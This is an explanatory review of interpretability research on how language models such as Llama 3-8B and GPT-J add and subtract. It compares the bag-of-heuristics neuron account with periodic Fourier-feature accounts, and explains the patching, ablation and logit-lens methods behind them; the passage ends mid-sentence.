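# How language models do arithmetic: the bag-of-heuristics and Fourier accounts

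## How a language model answers a sum, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs arithmetic into it, yet many such models complete "226-68=" with "158" without writing out any intermediate steps. Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gets about 96% of such subtractions right when both numbers lie between 0 and 300. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this behaviour by examining a network's weights and the values that pass through it.

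Researchers have proposed two explanations of how language models add and subtract. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that a model combines many narrow rules, each held by a single unit of the network. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that a model places numbers on circles and a line and adds them by rotation. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models with six to seven billion parameters, along with closely related versions of Llama 3. They also used mostly the same methods and shared many findings.

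### From the prompt to the answer

Llama 3-8B first cuts the text "226-68=" into four tokens, the units in which it handles text: "226", "-", "68" and "=". It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it:

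$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the "=" position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model answers "158" if that token has the highest logit.

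An attention head copies information from one position to another, while an MLP works on each position separately. The stream at "=" starts with no information about 226 or 68, so attention has to bring the operands there before any MLP can combine them. In Llama 3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues identified three heads that do this copying for all four basic operations. A head in layer 16 copies from the first operand, one in layer 15 from the second, and one in layer 2 from the operator. The results did not get worse when the researchers blocked all earlier flow of information into the positions these heads copy from. Each head therefore copies information about a single token, not a partial result of the subtraction.

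The first MLP, working at the operand positions, has units that respond to numbers above 100, to numbers near 17 or 170, and to numbers that end in 8. So the information about 68 that reaches the last position already includes some of its numerical properties as well as its identity. The MLPs in the second half of the network then write the answer into the stream at "=".

### What one neuron reads and writes

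An MLP consists of thousands of neurons (16,384 per layer in GPT-J). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of looking at them that nearly all later work on arithmetic adopts. Each neuron has a key, which is the pattern it reads from the stream, and a value, which is the vector it writes back. In GPT-J and Pythia, which use the plain form of MLP, the whole layer computes

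$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The product $x \cdot k_i$, the neuron's pre-activation, is large when the stream $x$ points in the direction of the key $k_i$. The fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activation into the activation. The usual choices of $\sigma$ leave large positive inputs almost unchanged and map strongly negative ones to about zero. The activation then sets how much of the value vector $v_i$ the neuron adds to the stream. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3-8B has a high activation on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226-68=", and its value vector raises the logits of numbers in that range.

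Llama uses a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two separate readings of the stream and multiplies them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i)\, d_i$$

A neuron here is a set of three vectors, the gate $g_i$, the up vector $u_i$ and the down vector $d_i$, and only the down vector is written to the stream. In Llama, $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The reading through the up vector can be negative, so a gated neuron can subtract its down vector as well as add it. It can also multiply a value that depends on one operand by a value that depends on the other. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, suspect that Llama 3.1-8B benefits from this multiplication on questions such as which month comes six months after August, because many of the neurons involved read one operand through the gate and the other through the up vector.

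Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J, because neurons without gating are easier to interpret, and modelled their pre-activations. Nikankin and colleagues focused on Llama 3-8B and plotted activations after the nonlinearity and gating. The two papers' neuron figures therefore show different quantities in different kinds of MLP.

### Finding the parts that matter

To find where in the network the answer is present, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream at one layer and one position. For arithmetic, the probe has a thousand outputs, one for each possible result, and it succeeds if it can pick out 158 from the stream while the model processes "226-68=". In Llama 3-8B, such probes work well only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 onwards. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated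 the test on the same model and found that layer 19 was the first at which a probe got more than half of the answers right. Accuracy peaked at 92% in layer 29. A probe shows that information is present in the stream, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests use directly. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, breaks it down into three runs of the model. For arithmetic, the researcher runs "226-68=" and then "21+17=", storing the internal activations of the second run. In a third run the model receives "226-68=" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. If the output shifts from 158 towards 38, that component carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. Nikankin and colleagues scored the shift with

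$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)$$

where $r$ is 158, $r'$ is 38, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02. Each bracket is then 1, and so is $E$. Because the changes are relative, a tiny probability that grows a hundredfold can dominate the score. The team therefore checked the measure against one based on logits, and the same components came out on top.

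The two teams patched in opposite directions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls these noising and denoising. Noising inserts activations from a different prompt into a correct run to find which parts are necessary for the answer. Denoising inserts activations from the correct run into a different one to find which parts are sufficient to restore the answer. The example with 226 and 68 is noising. Kantamneni and Tegmark used denoising. They ran a sum with a changed first operand, $a'+b$, inserted an activation from $a+b$, and measured how far the logit of the original answer rose. If several neurons each raise the logit of the same answer, noising one of them may have little effect because the others still raise it, which is one reason researchers also intervene on whole groups.

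Ablation is the blunter way of intervening on a group. The researcher sets the group's activations to zero, or to their average over many prompts, and sees what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Feucht and colleagues cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24% by setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero.

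The reverse experiment keeps a chosen set of components, a circuit, and ablates everything else. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance survives:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(c)$ is its value when only the circuit $c$ is intact, $NL(\varnothing)$ when every component is at its average, and $NL(M)$ for the whole model. On prompts like "226-68=" that the model answers correctly, $NL(M)$ is 1. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3-8B has a high faithfulness, averaging 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness measures how strongly the circuit supports the right answer, which is related to the share of sums it gets right but is not the same. For example, if $NL(\varnothing)$ were 0.5 on some prompt, a circuit with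 an $NL$ of 0.98 would have a faithfulness of 0.96 there, but it would still get the sum wrong, because an $NL$ below 1 means that a wrong answer has the highest logit.

Another tool, the logit lens, helps show what a component writes. It applies the model's final matrix to an internal vector, as though the vector were already the finished stream. For the value vector of one neuron in layer 31 of Llama 3-8B, the highest-scoring numbers are 254, 255, 253, 256 and 250, so that neuron evidently promotes answers in the low-to-middle 250s. The method works less well in earlier layers. A neuron in layer 16 that responds to small operands yields 922, 169, 322 and 258, which looks like noise. Its output may well serve as input to later layers, whereas the logit lens can only translate vectors into output tokens.

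### The circuit that both accounts start from

Researchers had mapped the general layout of the arithmetic circuit before either explanation appeared. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched whole attention and MLP layers in GPT-J and three other models while the models answered questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" Patching had large effects in the first MLP at the operands and, at the last position, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

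Large effects alone could not show which of these sites hold the operands and which hold the result. The team therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that share an answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. When the answers differed, the MLPs in the second half of GPT-J's layers, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the combined effect of all MLPs (measured on a logarithmic scale). When the answers matched, their share fell to 4.4%, while the effect of attention changed little. This is good evidence that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt and that the late MLPs supply the result. The MLPs' share was also low, at 8.7%, when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, so in arithmetic they do more than output a number.

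Later work separated individual attention heads, which Stolfo and colleagues had not done, and found that few are needed. In Llama 3-8B, six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, though multiplication takes 20. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark recovered 84% of the effect of all 448 heads with 20 of them, and 95% of the effect of all 28 MLPs with 11. Few MLP neurons are needed either. In the later layers of Llama 3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, are enough for high faithfulness. The two accounts therefore agree on where the sum happens but differ over what the late MLPs do with the operands they receive.

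Both teams also used only sums in which each operand and the answer are single tokens. Llama 3 has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, and Kantamneni and Tegmark give upper limits of 361 for GPT-J and 557 for Pythia-6.9B. This restriction makes the experiments much simpler, since one pass through the network produces the entire answer. A model that wrote 158 digit by digit would have to choose the hundreds digit before writing the units, so it would need to allow for carrying and borrowing in advance. The original LLaMA does split numbers into digits, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that such a model might lead to different conclusions. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Small models that learned addition from scratch had to compute sums modulo 1000 when answers were spread over several tokens, but could use any of several strategies when each answer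 was a single token.

### A table, a set of rules or an algorithm

With operands from 0 to 300, each operation has 90,601 possible pairs. A model could in principle store the answers as a table, in which case it should fail on pairs that were not in its training data. It might instead have learned partial rules, none of which determines the answer alone, and its mistakes should then depend on which rules apply and how strongly each one affects the answer. Or it might have learned an algorithm, a single procedure that works the same way for every pair, like the column subtraction taught in school.

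The evidence comes from open models that are small by present standards, answering in a single pass. Today's strongest systems can also write out intermediate steps or pass the sum to a calculator, but these experiments cover neither. The question is whether the late MLPs that compute 226 − 68 = 158 in a single pass have learned a table of answers, a collection of partial rules, or an algorithm.

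## The case for a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Llama 3-8B subtracts 68 from 226 with a collection of partial rules. They call each neuron's rule a heuristic, and the collection a bag because they think the rules work independently and in no particular order. The model answers 158 because the heuristics that apply to "226-68=" together raise the logit for 158 above the logit for every other number.

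The team repeated the main experiments on Llama 3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. With operands from 0 to 300 and no worked examples in the prompt, both Llama models get 97% of additions right. GPT-J gets 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right, and Pythia gets 30% and 4%. The team traced the circuits on problems that each model answers correctly, so the findings for GPT-J and Pythia describe the minority of problems that they can solve.

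### The neurons and their rules

To find the important neurons, the team patched single neurons in the later layers and ranked them by their average effect on the answer. Different operations relied on partly different neurons. On average, 54% of the neurons important for at least one of two operations were important for both. The team therefore analysed a separate circuit for each operation, made up of the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in all.

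The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with one operand along each side. A neuron that responds to a range of one operand produces a horizontal or vertical band. A neuron that responds to a range of results produces a diagonal band, because all pairs with the same sum (or the same difference) lie on a diagonal. Neurons that respond to remainders or digits produce repeating stripes. The team identified five types of rule from these plots.

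| Type of rule | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in a certain interval | Layer 31, addition: result from 240 to 270 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Layer 29, subtraction: result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Layer 31, addition: result ends in 64 |
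| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Layer 30, subtraction: promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Layer 24: result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

For addition and subtraction, the team tried ranges with lengths of 10, 30, 50 and 100. The modulo rules covered remainders after division by 2 through 9, 11, 13 and 15. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so it counts as a digit pattern.

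The team also distinguished direct from indirect heuristics. A neuron with a direct heuristic, such as the one for results from 240 to 270, responds to a combination of both operands, and its value vector raises the logits of the matching results. A neuron with an indirect heuristic responds to a single operand, and its value vector often has no recognisable connection to any answer. This is expected, since knowing that the second operand ends in 8 does not narrow down the last digit of the result until the first operand is also known. The team interprets indirect neurons as writing features into the residual stream for later neurons to use.

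### Matching neurons to rules

With thousands of neurons to sort, the team automated the matching. The procedure takes one neuron and one candidate rule at a time, and works as follows for the rule "the result of the subtraction is from 150 to 180":

1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of operands.
2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's value vector, and multiply the activation on each pair by the logit of that pair's correct answer. The product estimates how much the neuron helps the model to get that particular subtraction right. (For an indirect rule, skip this step and use the activation alone.)
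3. Count the pairs that satisfy the rule. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 4,216 of them.
4. Take the 4,216 pairs on which the neuron scores highest, and find the share of these that satisfy the rule.

In symbols, if $P_H$ is the set of pairs that satisfy rule $H$, and $P_n$ is the equally large set of pairs on which neuron $n$ scores highest, the match is

$$s(n,H) = \frac{|P_n \cap P_H|}{|P_H|}$$

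The neuron receives the label if $s$ is at least 0.6, which here means at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 pairs have a result in the range. One neuron can receive several labels. For example, the neuron for results from 240 to 270 also has the labels "result from 250 to 300" and "tens digit of the result is 5".

For each operation, this procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 important neurons. The team looked at neurons among the rest and could not clearly identify a pattern.

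### How the rules combine on 226 − 68

Several of these neurons respond to "226-68=". One fires when the second operand is between 5 and 25 more than a multiple of 50, and 68 is 18 more than 50. It is an indirect neuron, so it probably contributes through later layers. Another is the neuron in layer 24 that responds to results between 150 and 180, and a third responds to results that end in 8. Together, the last two conditions leave three candidates: 158, 168 and 178. A rule for results with 5 as the tens digit would single out 158, and so would a rule for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

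In a simplified example with three neurons, one adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does so for every number that ends in 8, and the third for every number with a tens digit of 5. The logit of 158 rises by 3. Those of 157, 168 and 258 rise by 2, and no other logit rises by more than 2. The model therefore answers 158, although no single neuron stores that answer or could determine it.

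Without the neuron for the tens digit, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. The actual model has many more neurons with overlapping rules, so losing one rule might only reduce the correct answer's lead. Unlike an entry in a table of answers, the rule for results from 150 to 180 covers thousands of subtractions, including any that were missing from the training data.

### Removing and altering the neurons

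A label describes only when a neuron fires, so Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons in two ways to test whether the model's arithmetic depends on them.

In the knockout by rule, they set the activations of all neurons with a given label to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that satisfy the rule and 100 that do not. The model had previously answered all of these problems correctly. Accuracy on the problems that satisfy the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell to 56% for addition, compared with 86% on the other problems, and to 64% for subtraction, compared with 88%. The gap was narrower for multiplication and division.

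The model therefore still solved most of the problems whose rule the team had removed. The researchers give two explanations. Some neurons fire for only some of the problems their label covers, so they contributed little to the rest. Each problem also satisfies several rules, so the remaining rules still support the right answer. If the second explanation is right, removing many of the rules that apply to one problem should do far more damage.

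The researchers tested this prediction by removing neurons chosen for each prompt. For "226-68=", for example, they used the operands and the correct answer to list the rules that apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the relevant neurons than in the control. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The effect was larger in Llama 3-70B than in GPT-J or Pythia.

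This is good evidence that the labels pick out the neurons a problem depends on, but weaker evidence about how those neurons produce the answer. A neuron whose rule does not apply to a problem is likely to have a low activation on it, and setting a low activation to zero changes little. So any labelling that correctly predicted which neurons are active would probably pass the same test.

Knockouts are also limited because they can only break an answer. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answer to a specific wrong one. They selected the 320 neurons in Llama 3-8B with the greatest effect on addition. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the selected neurons' activations,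 and used its weights to rank the neurons by importance for each digit.

To turn an answer that ends in 6 into one that ends in 7, the researchers set the 50 most important neurons for a final 6 to zero and the 50 most important neurons for a final 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. The model might then answer "120+16=" with 137. Across all pairs of digits, the final digit changed as intended in 81% of cases. The method succeeded in 68% of cases for the tens digit and, with 100 neurons, in 39% for the hundreds digit. The success rate for the final digit was lower in two other models, at 49% in Llama 3.2-3B and 42% in Llama 3-70B.

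These results support the bag of heuristics more directly than the knockouts do. A small group of neurons controls one digit of the answer, as the account predicts. If the neurons were merely necessary for arithmetic in some general way, interfering with them should produce random mistakes.

### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a bag of heuristics could produce Llama 3-8B's mistakes. The model might have too few heuristics for some problems, or the heuristics might be there but give the right answer too little support.

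To decide between these, they compared 50 problems the model had answered correctly with 50 it had answered incorrectly. On average, slightly more heuristic neurons had labels that applied to the problems it got wrong. But together, all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer somewhat less on those problems. For instance, a neuron may fire for most even first operands but not for 226, or its value vector may raise the logit of 158 only a little.

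The difference in support was slight and the sample small, so this comparison cannot explain individual mistakes. It also covers only the correct answer, and a model can go wrong because a competing answer receives too much support. Still, the comparison fits well with a result from Du and colleagues. Llama 3-8B got the final digit wrong in 388 of their additions, and they corrected 213 of these by strengthening the neurons for the right digit and silencing those for the wrong one. So in more than half of the failures, the neurons needed for the right digit were present but not active enough.

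Nikankin and colleagues took the lack of an algorithm to suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, because adjusting a finished model's activations may not be enough. The 213 corrections do not refute this, since Du and colleagues had to know the right digit before they could strengthen it.

### How the rules develop during training

A finished model might contain the remains of an earlier method, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for one in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B. They examined a version every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The version from step 23,000 was the first to do reasonably well at arithmetic by Pythia's modest standards.

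The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had their final label rose gradually over training. Earlier versions of the model also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but these mattered less. At each stage, the neurons that would keep their labels to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. The team repeated the knockout by prompt on every version, using 50 correctly answered problems per operation, and removing the relevant neurons always caused a large drop in accuracy.

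On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues infer that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to exist at any of these stages. The experiment counts against a second mechanism in other neurons, which should have kept working when they removed the heuristic neurons. It cannot exclude an algorithm that runs through the heuristic neurons, because removing those neurons would disable the algorithm too. Pythia also never becomes good at subtraction, so its training history may not be a reliable guide to how Llama 3-8B learned.

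### Symbols, word problems and code

All of these experiments used bare expressions such as "226-68=". People also pose the same calculation as a word problem or a line of Python, and models often succeed in one format and fail in another. Llama 3-8B, for example, gets 97% of multiplications right in Python code but only 65% in word problems. A bag of heuristics could explain such differences if the model used a different bag for each format.

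Naganna and colleagues tested this on Llama 3-8B and two smaller Llama models, with one and three billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons separately for each format. To save computation, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each neuron, then patched only the top 2,000 candidates in each layer to measure the effect exactly. As in the earlier study, they kept the top 200.

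The three rankings overlapped most when the researchers compared only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap shrank as they included lower-ranked neurons. This suggests that all three formats share a core of important neurons and that each also uses some less important ones of its own.

The team then tested whether the shared neurons are sufficient and necessary. When they replaced the activations of all other neurons in the later layers with averages, the model kept almost all of its performance on addition and subtraction, as long as they drew the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. When they instead replaced only the shared neurons' activations, faithfulness fell quickly, while replacing those of the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and earlier MLPs intact throughout, so the results apply only to the last stage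 of the calculation.

They also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. When they copied from code or word problems to symbols, using the shared neurons from the top 50 per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying random neurons' activations instead corrected almost none.

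Naganna and colleagues concluded that the formats share a circuit and that failures in one format mostly come from wrong activations in it. The copying experiment supports only part of this. It shows that the shared neurons write answers in the same way in all three formats, but not why their activations were wrong in the failed run. By the last position, these neurons are already writing the correct answer in the successful run, so copying their activations should transfer that answer regardless of what went wrong in the failed run. The cause could lie in earlier layers or in the attention heads.

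The neurons' labels were less stable than their importance. Among the shared neurons for addition that had a label, 54% belonged to the same families of rules in all three formats, compared with 24% for subtraction and an average of 31% over the four operations. Chance would give about 5% for addition and 1% for subtraction. Partial agreement was much more common. For an average neuron, any two formats had about three quarters of their families in common. Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off at 0.6, since a neuron that matches a rule at 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another loses its label despite changing little.

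### How far to trust the labels

Much of the case depends on labels that people designed. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they could only define rules people would recognise, and that the model may divide up numbers in other ways. They had no independent record of what any neuron does, so they set the threshold for a match at 0.6 after estimating by hand how many false and missed matches each value would produce.

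A threshold of 0.6 allows up to 40% of a neuron's highest-scoring problems to break the rule. A score of 0.6 is also much less impressive for a broad rule than for a narrow one. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron with no pattern would score about 0.5 on that rule. Only 9% of the subtractions with a non-negative result have a result between 150 and 180, so such a neuron would score about 0.09 on that rule. Even a narrow label can be imprecise. The ten numbers that the "divisible by 8" neuron promotes most are all multiples of 16, yet the team found no neuron that passed the test for divisibility by 16.

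Other researchers who used the same threshold labelled a smaller share of neurons than the original 91%. Naganna and colleagues labelled 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition, or 76%, though they labelled 95% for subtraction. Du and colleagues matched only 66 of their 320 neurons, but they tried only rules about single digits of the result, not rules about ranges, remainders or operands, so a lower figure was likely. Their classifier still predicted each digit from the activations of the same 320 neurons with more than 90% accuracy. Many of these neurons evidently carry information about a digit even though the digit does not determine when they fire most strongly. A method that uses only a neuron's highest-scoring problems misses this information.

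This makes it less certain that each neuron implements one simple rule. Many neurons may respond to something more complicated that a simple rule approximates. The finding that a small set of neurons produces the answers is unaffected, because it rests on patching and ablation rather than on the labels.

### Whether the bag is unordered

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as an unordered combination of heuristics. For direct heuristics, the lack of order follows largely from the architecture, because the residual stream sums the neurons' outputs and a sum is the same in any order. But indirect heuristics prepare features for later neurons, so the order of the layers matters for at least part of the bag.

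The knockouts show that the neurons matter, especially for problems that fit their labels. This would also be true if the neurons were parts of a more organised procedure, so the knockouts do not settle whether the rules are independent of one another. A more direct test would replace every neuron's activation with the value its label predicts and check whether the model still answers 158. If it did, the rules alone would be enough to explain the answer.

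Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found signs of more organisation. They looked for neurons in Llama 3-8B whose activations distinguish between calculations at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 and 1 + 2 in the units. They found a group for each of the units, tens and hundreds, with little overlap. They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group handles only the units, the answer should become 573.

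In additions of this kind, the intervention produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The main experiments used only sums without carrying. When the researchers copied in units from a sum with carrying, the model mostly changed the units but not the tens, which suggests that it handles carrying elsewhere.

Baeumel and colleagues also plotted the activations of the top neurons in each group and found many of the familiar heuristics. A neuron that responds to even results belonged to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They propose that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits for single digits, but they describe this part of their work as preliminary. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of their groups, compared with the 1.5%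 that Nikankin and colleagues needed, so the groups must include many neurons that contribute little.

If this proposal is right, the rules are more closely related than the word "bag" implies. Their effects could still add together, with some neurons raising the logits of numbers that end in 8 and others raising the logits of numbers in the 100s. The grouping does not explain how any single neuron detects its pattern.

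That gap is larger than it may seem, because most of the rules concern the result. Naganna and colleagues labeled the shared addition neurons on symbolic prompts, and nearly four fifths of those labels describe the answer, while the rest describe the operands. A neuron that fires for results ending in 8 must somehow get the 8 from the operands in 226 − 68, and its label doesn't specify how.

In experiments by Du and colleagues, changing a final 0 to a 1 worked in 98.6% of cases, changing it to a 9 worked in 93.4%, and changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. If the neurons treated the digits as points on a line, changing 0 to 9 should have been harder than changing 0 to 4. The digits 0 and 9 are neighbours only if the digits form a circle, and Du and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from the way the model represents numbers.

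## Periodic number features and where they come from

Du and colleagues' results suggest that Llama 3-8B stores digits on a circle. Other researchers have looked for such circles directly, often in a model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. They found repeating patterns in almost every model they examined. Researchers took longer to establish when these patterns contain usable information about a number and whether models rely on them to add.

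### A number as a set of angles

Picture a dial whose pointer advances by the same angle each time a number goes up by one, and returns to its starting point after $T$ steps. A Fourier feature of period $T$ gives the pointer's position for the number $n$ as two coordinates:

$$f_T(n) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

The angle is 360° times $n/T$, ignoring complete turns. The number 17 has these positions on four such circles:

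| Period | Angle of 17 | Coordinates | Other numbers at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | (−1, 0) | All other odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 27, 37 and so on |
| 100 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | 117, 217, 317 and so on |

Short periods separate neighbouring numbers well but put many numbers at the same point. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 17 and 18 are 36° apart, while 17 and 27 coincide. On the circle of period 100, the numbers 17 and 27 are 36° apart, but 17 and 18 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. Together, the two circles identify any number below 100 with a fair margin for error. On the circle of period 2, the sine is always zero, so the numbers occupy just two opposite points.

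In a model, each circle lies in a plane in activation space. If the directions $u$ and $v$ span the plane for period 10, the embedding of 17 contains $-0.31u - 0.95v$, added to everything else the vector encodes.

Angles are convenient for arithmetic because they add. On the circle of period 10, 15 is at 180° and 93 is at 108°. These angles add up to 288°, the position of numbers that end in 8, including 15 + 93 = 108. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix, which combines several circles and a straight line, to a model's representations of numbers, then based their Clock algorithm on the addition of angles.

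### Spikes in the embeddings

The usual way to search for circles is the discrete Fourier transform. For the embeddings $e(0), \dots, e(N-1)$ of $N$ consecutive numbers, it computes

$$F_\nu = N^{-1/2}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\bigl(\cos 2\pi\nu n - i\sin 2\pi\nu n\bigr)\,e(n)$$

where $\nu$ is a frequency, $1/\nu$ the corresponding period and $i$ the imaginary unit. The factor in brackets moves around a circle at a steady rate as $n$ increases. If part of the embedding repeats at the same rate, its contributions line up and the sum is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel. The squared length of $F_\nu$ is the power at that frequency, and a spike at period 10 means that the power there is well above the power at nearby frequencies.

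In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of GPT-2-XL. The period of 2.5 follows from counting in tens, because any pattern over the whole numbers that repeats every ten is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. Adding 1 to a number moves it 144° around the circle of period 2.5, so the numbers return to the start after five steps. This circle therefore distinguishes the same five remainders after division by 5 as the circle of period 5, but in a different order.

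### Approximation and classification in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues also provided the first evidence that a pretrained language model uses these features to add. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." The operands went up to 260, which kept every sum within 520, the largest number the model can write as a single token. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly.

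The team used the logit lens to track the model's prediction across layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was seldom right but often within 10 of the right answer. When the team examined the output of each layer separately, they found that most MLPs raised the logits of numbers near 108, which they call approximation. Other outputs raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 had its largest components at periods 5 and 10.

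Waves with long periods approximate the answer. A wave of period 520 has one broad hump over the whole range of answers, and the model does not place its peak exactly. Keeping only this component of each layer's output gave answers that were wrong more than 96% of the time but clustered around the correct sum. Keeping only the component of period 2 gave answers that were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. For 15 + 93, the five largest components of the final logits were enough to place the highest peak at 108. The short waves distinguish 108 from its neighbours, so the long waves only need to be roughly right.

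To test whether the model depends on these waves, the team filtered them out. The filter replaces a layer's output with the closest vector whose effect on the number logits contains none of the unwanted frequencies. The researchers counted periods of 10.4 or less as high frequencies, a group that includes the spikes at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Accuracy after filtering was as follows:

| Outputs filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
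|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

The mistakes also changed as expected. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 while getting the last digit right. Without high frequencies in attention, it missed by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLPs mainly approximate and attention mainly classifies, though the roles overlap. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, but removing them from both the MLPs and attention lowers it by 51 points more than removing them from attention alone. The MLPs evidently also supply information about remainders, and this information matters most when attention does not supply it.

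The role of attention is surprising because, in the circuits of GPT-J and Llama 3-8B, attention copies operands and the late MLPs produce the result. The two findings may be compatible, because the filter acts on what a layer writes, even if the model computed it elsewhere. The question has several tokens after the second operand, so an earlier MLP could compute a remainder at one of them and an attention head could then copy it to the end.

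### Embeddings as a head start

The same team then trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from random initial weights, with no pretraining on text. It reached 94.44% accuracy and developed no spikes in its embeddings or layer outputs. Its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right one, as expected if the model uses approximation without classification.

The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, did much worse when trained from random weights, reaching 53.95% accuracy. When it was given the pretrained model's embeddings and only the remaining layers were trained, it reached 100% in all five runs and learned faster. Pretrained embeddings therefore contain something that makes exact addition much easier to learn. The periodic features are the obvious candidate, but the experiment transferred the entire embeddings. Removing only the periodic part before training would test their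 role more directly.

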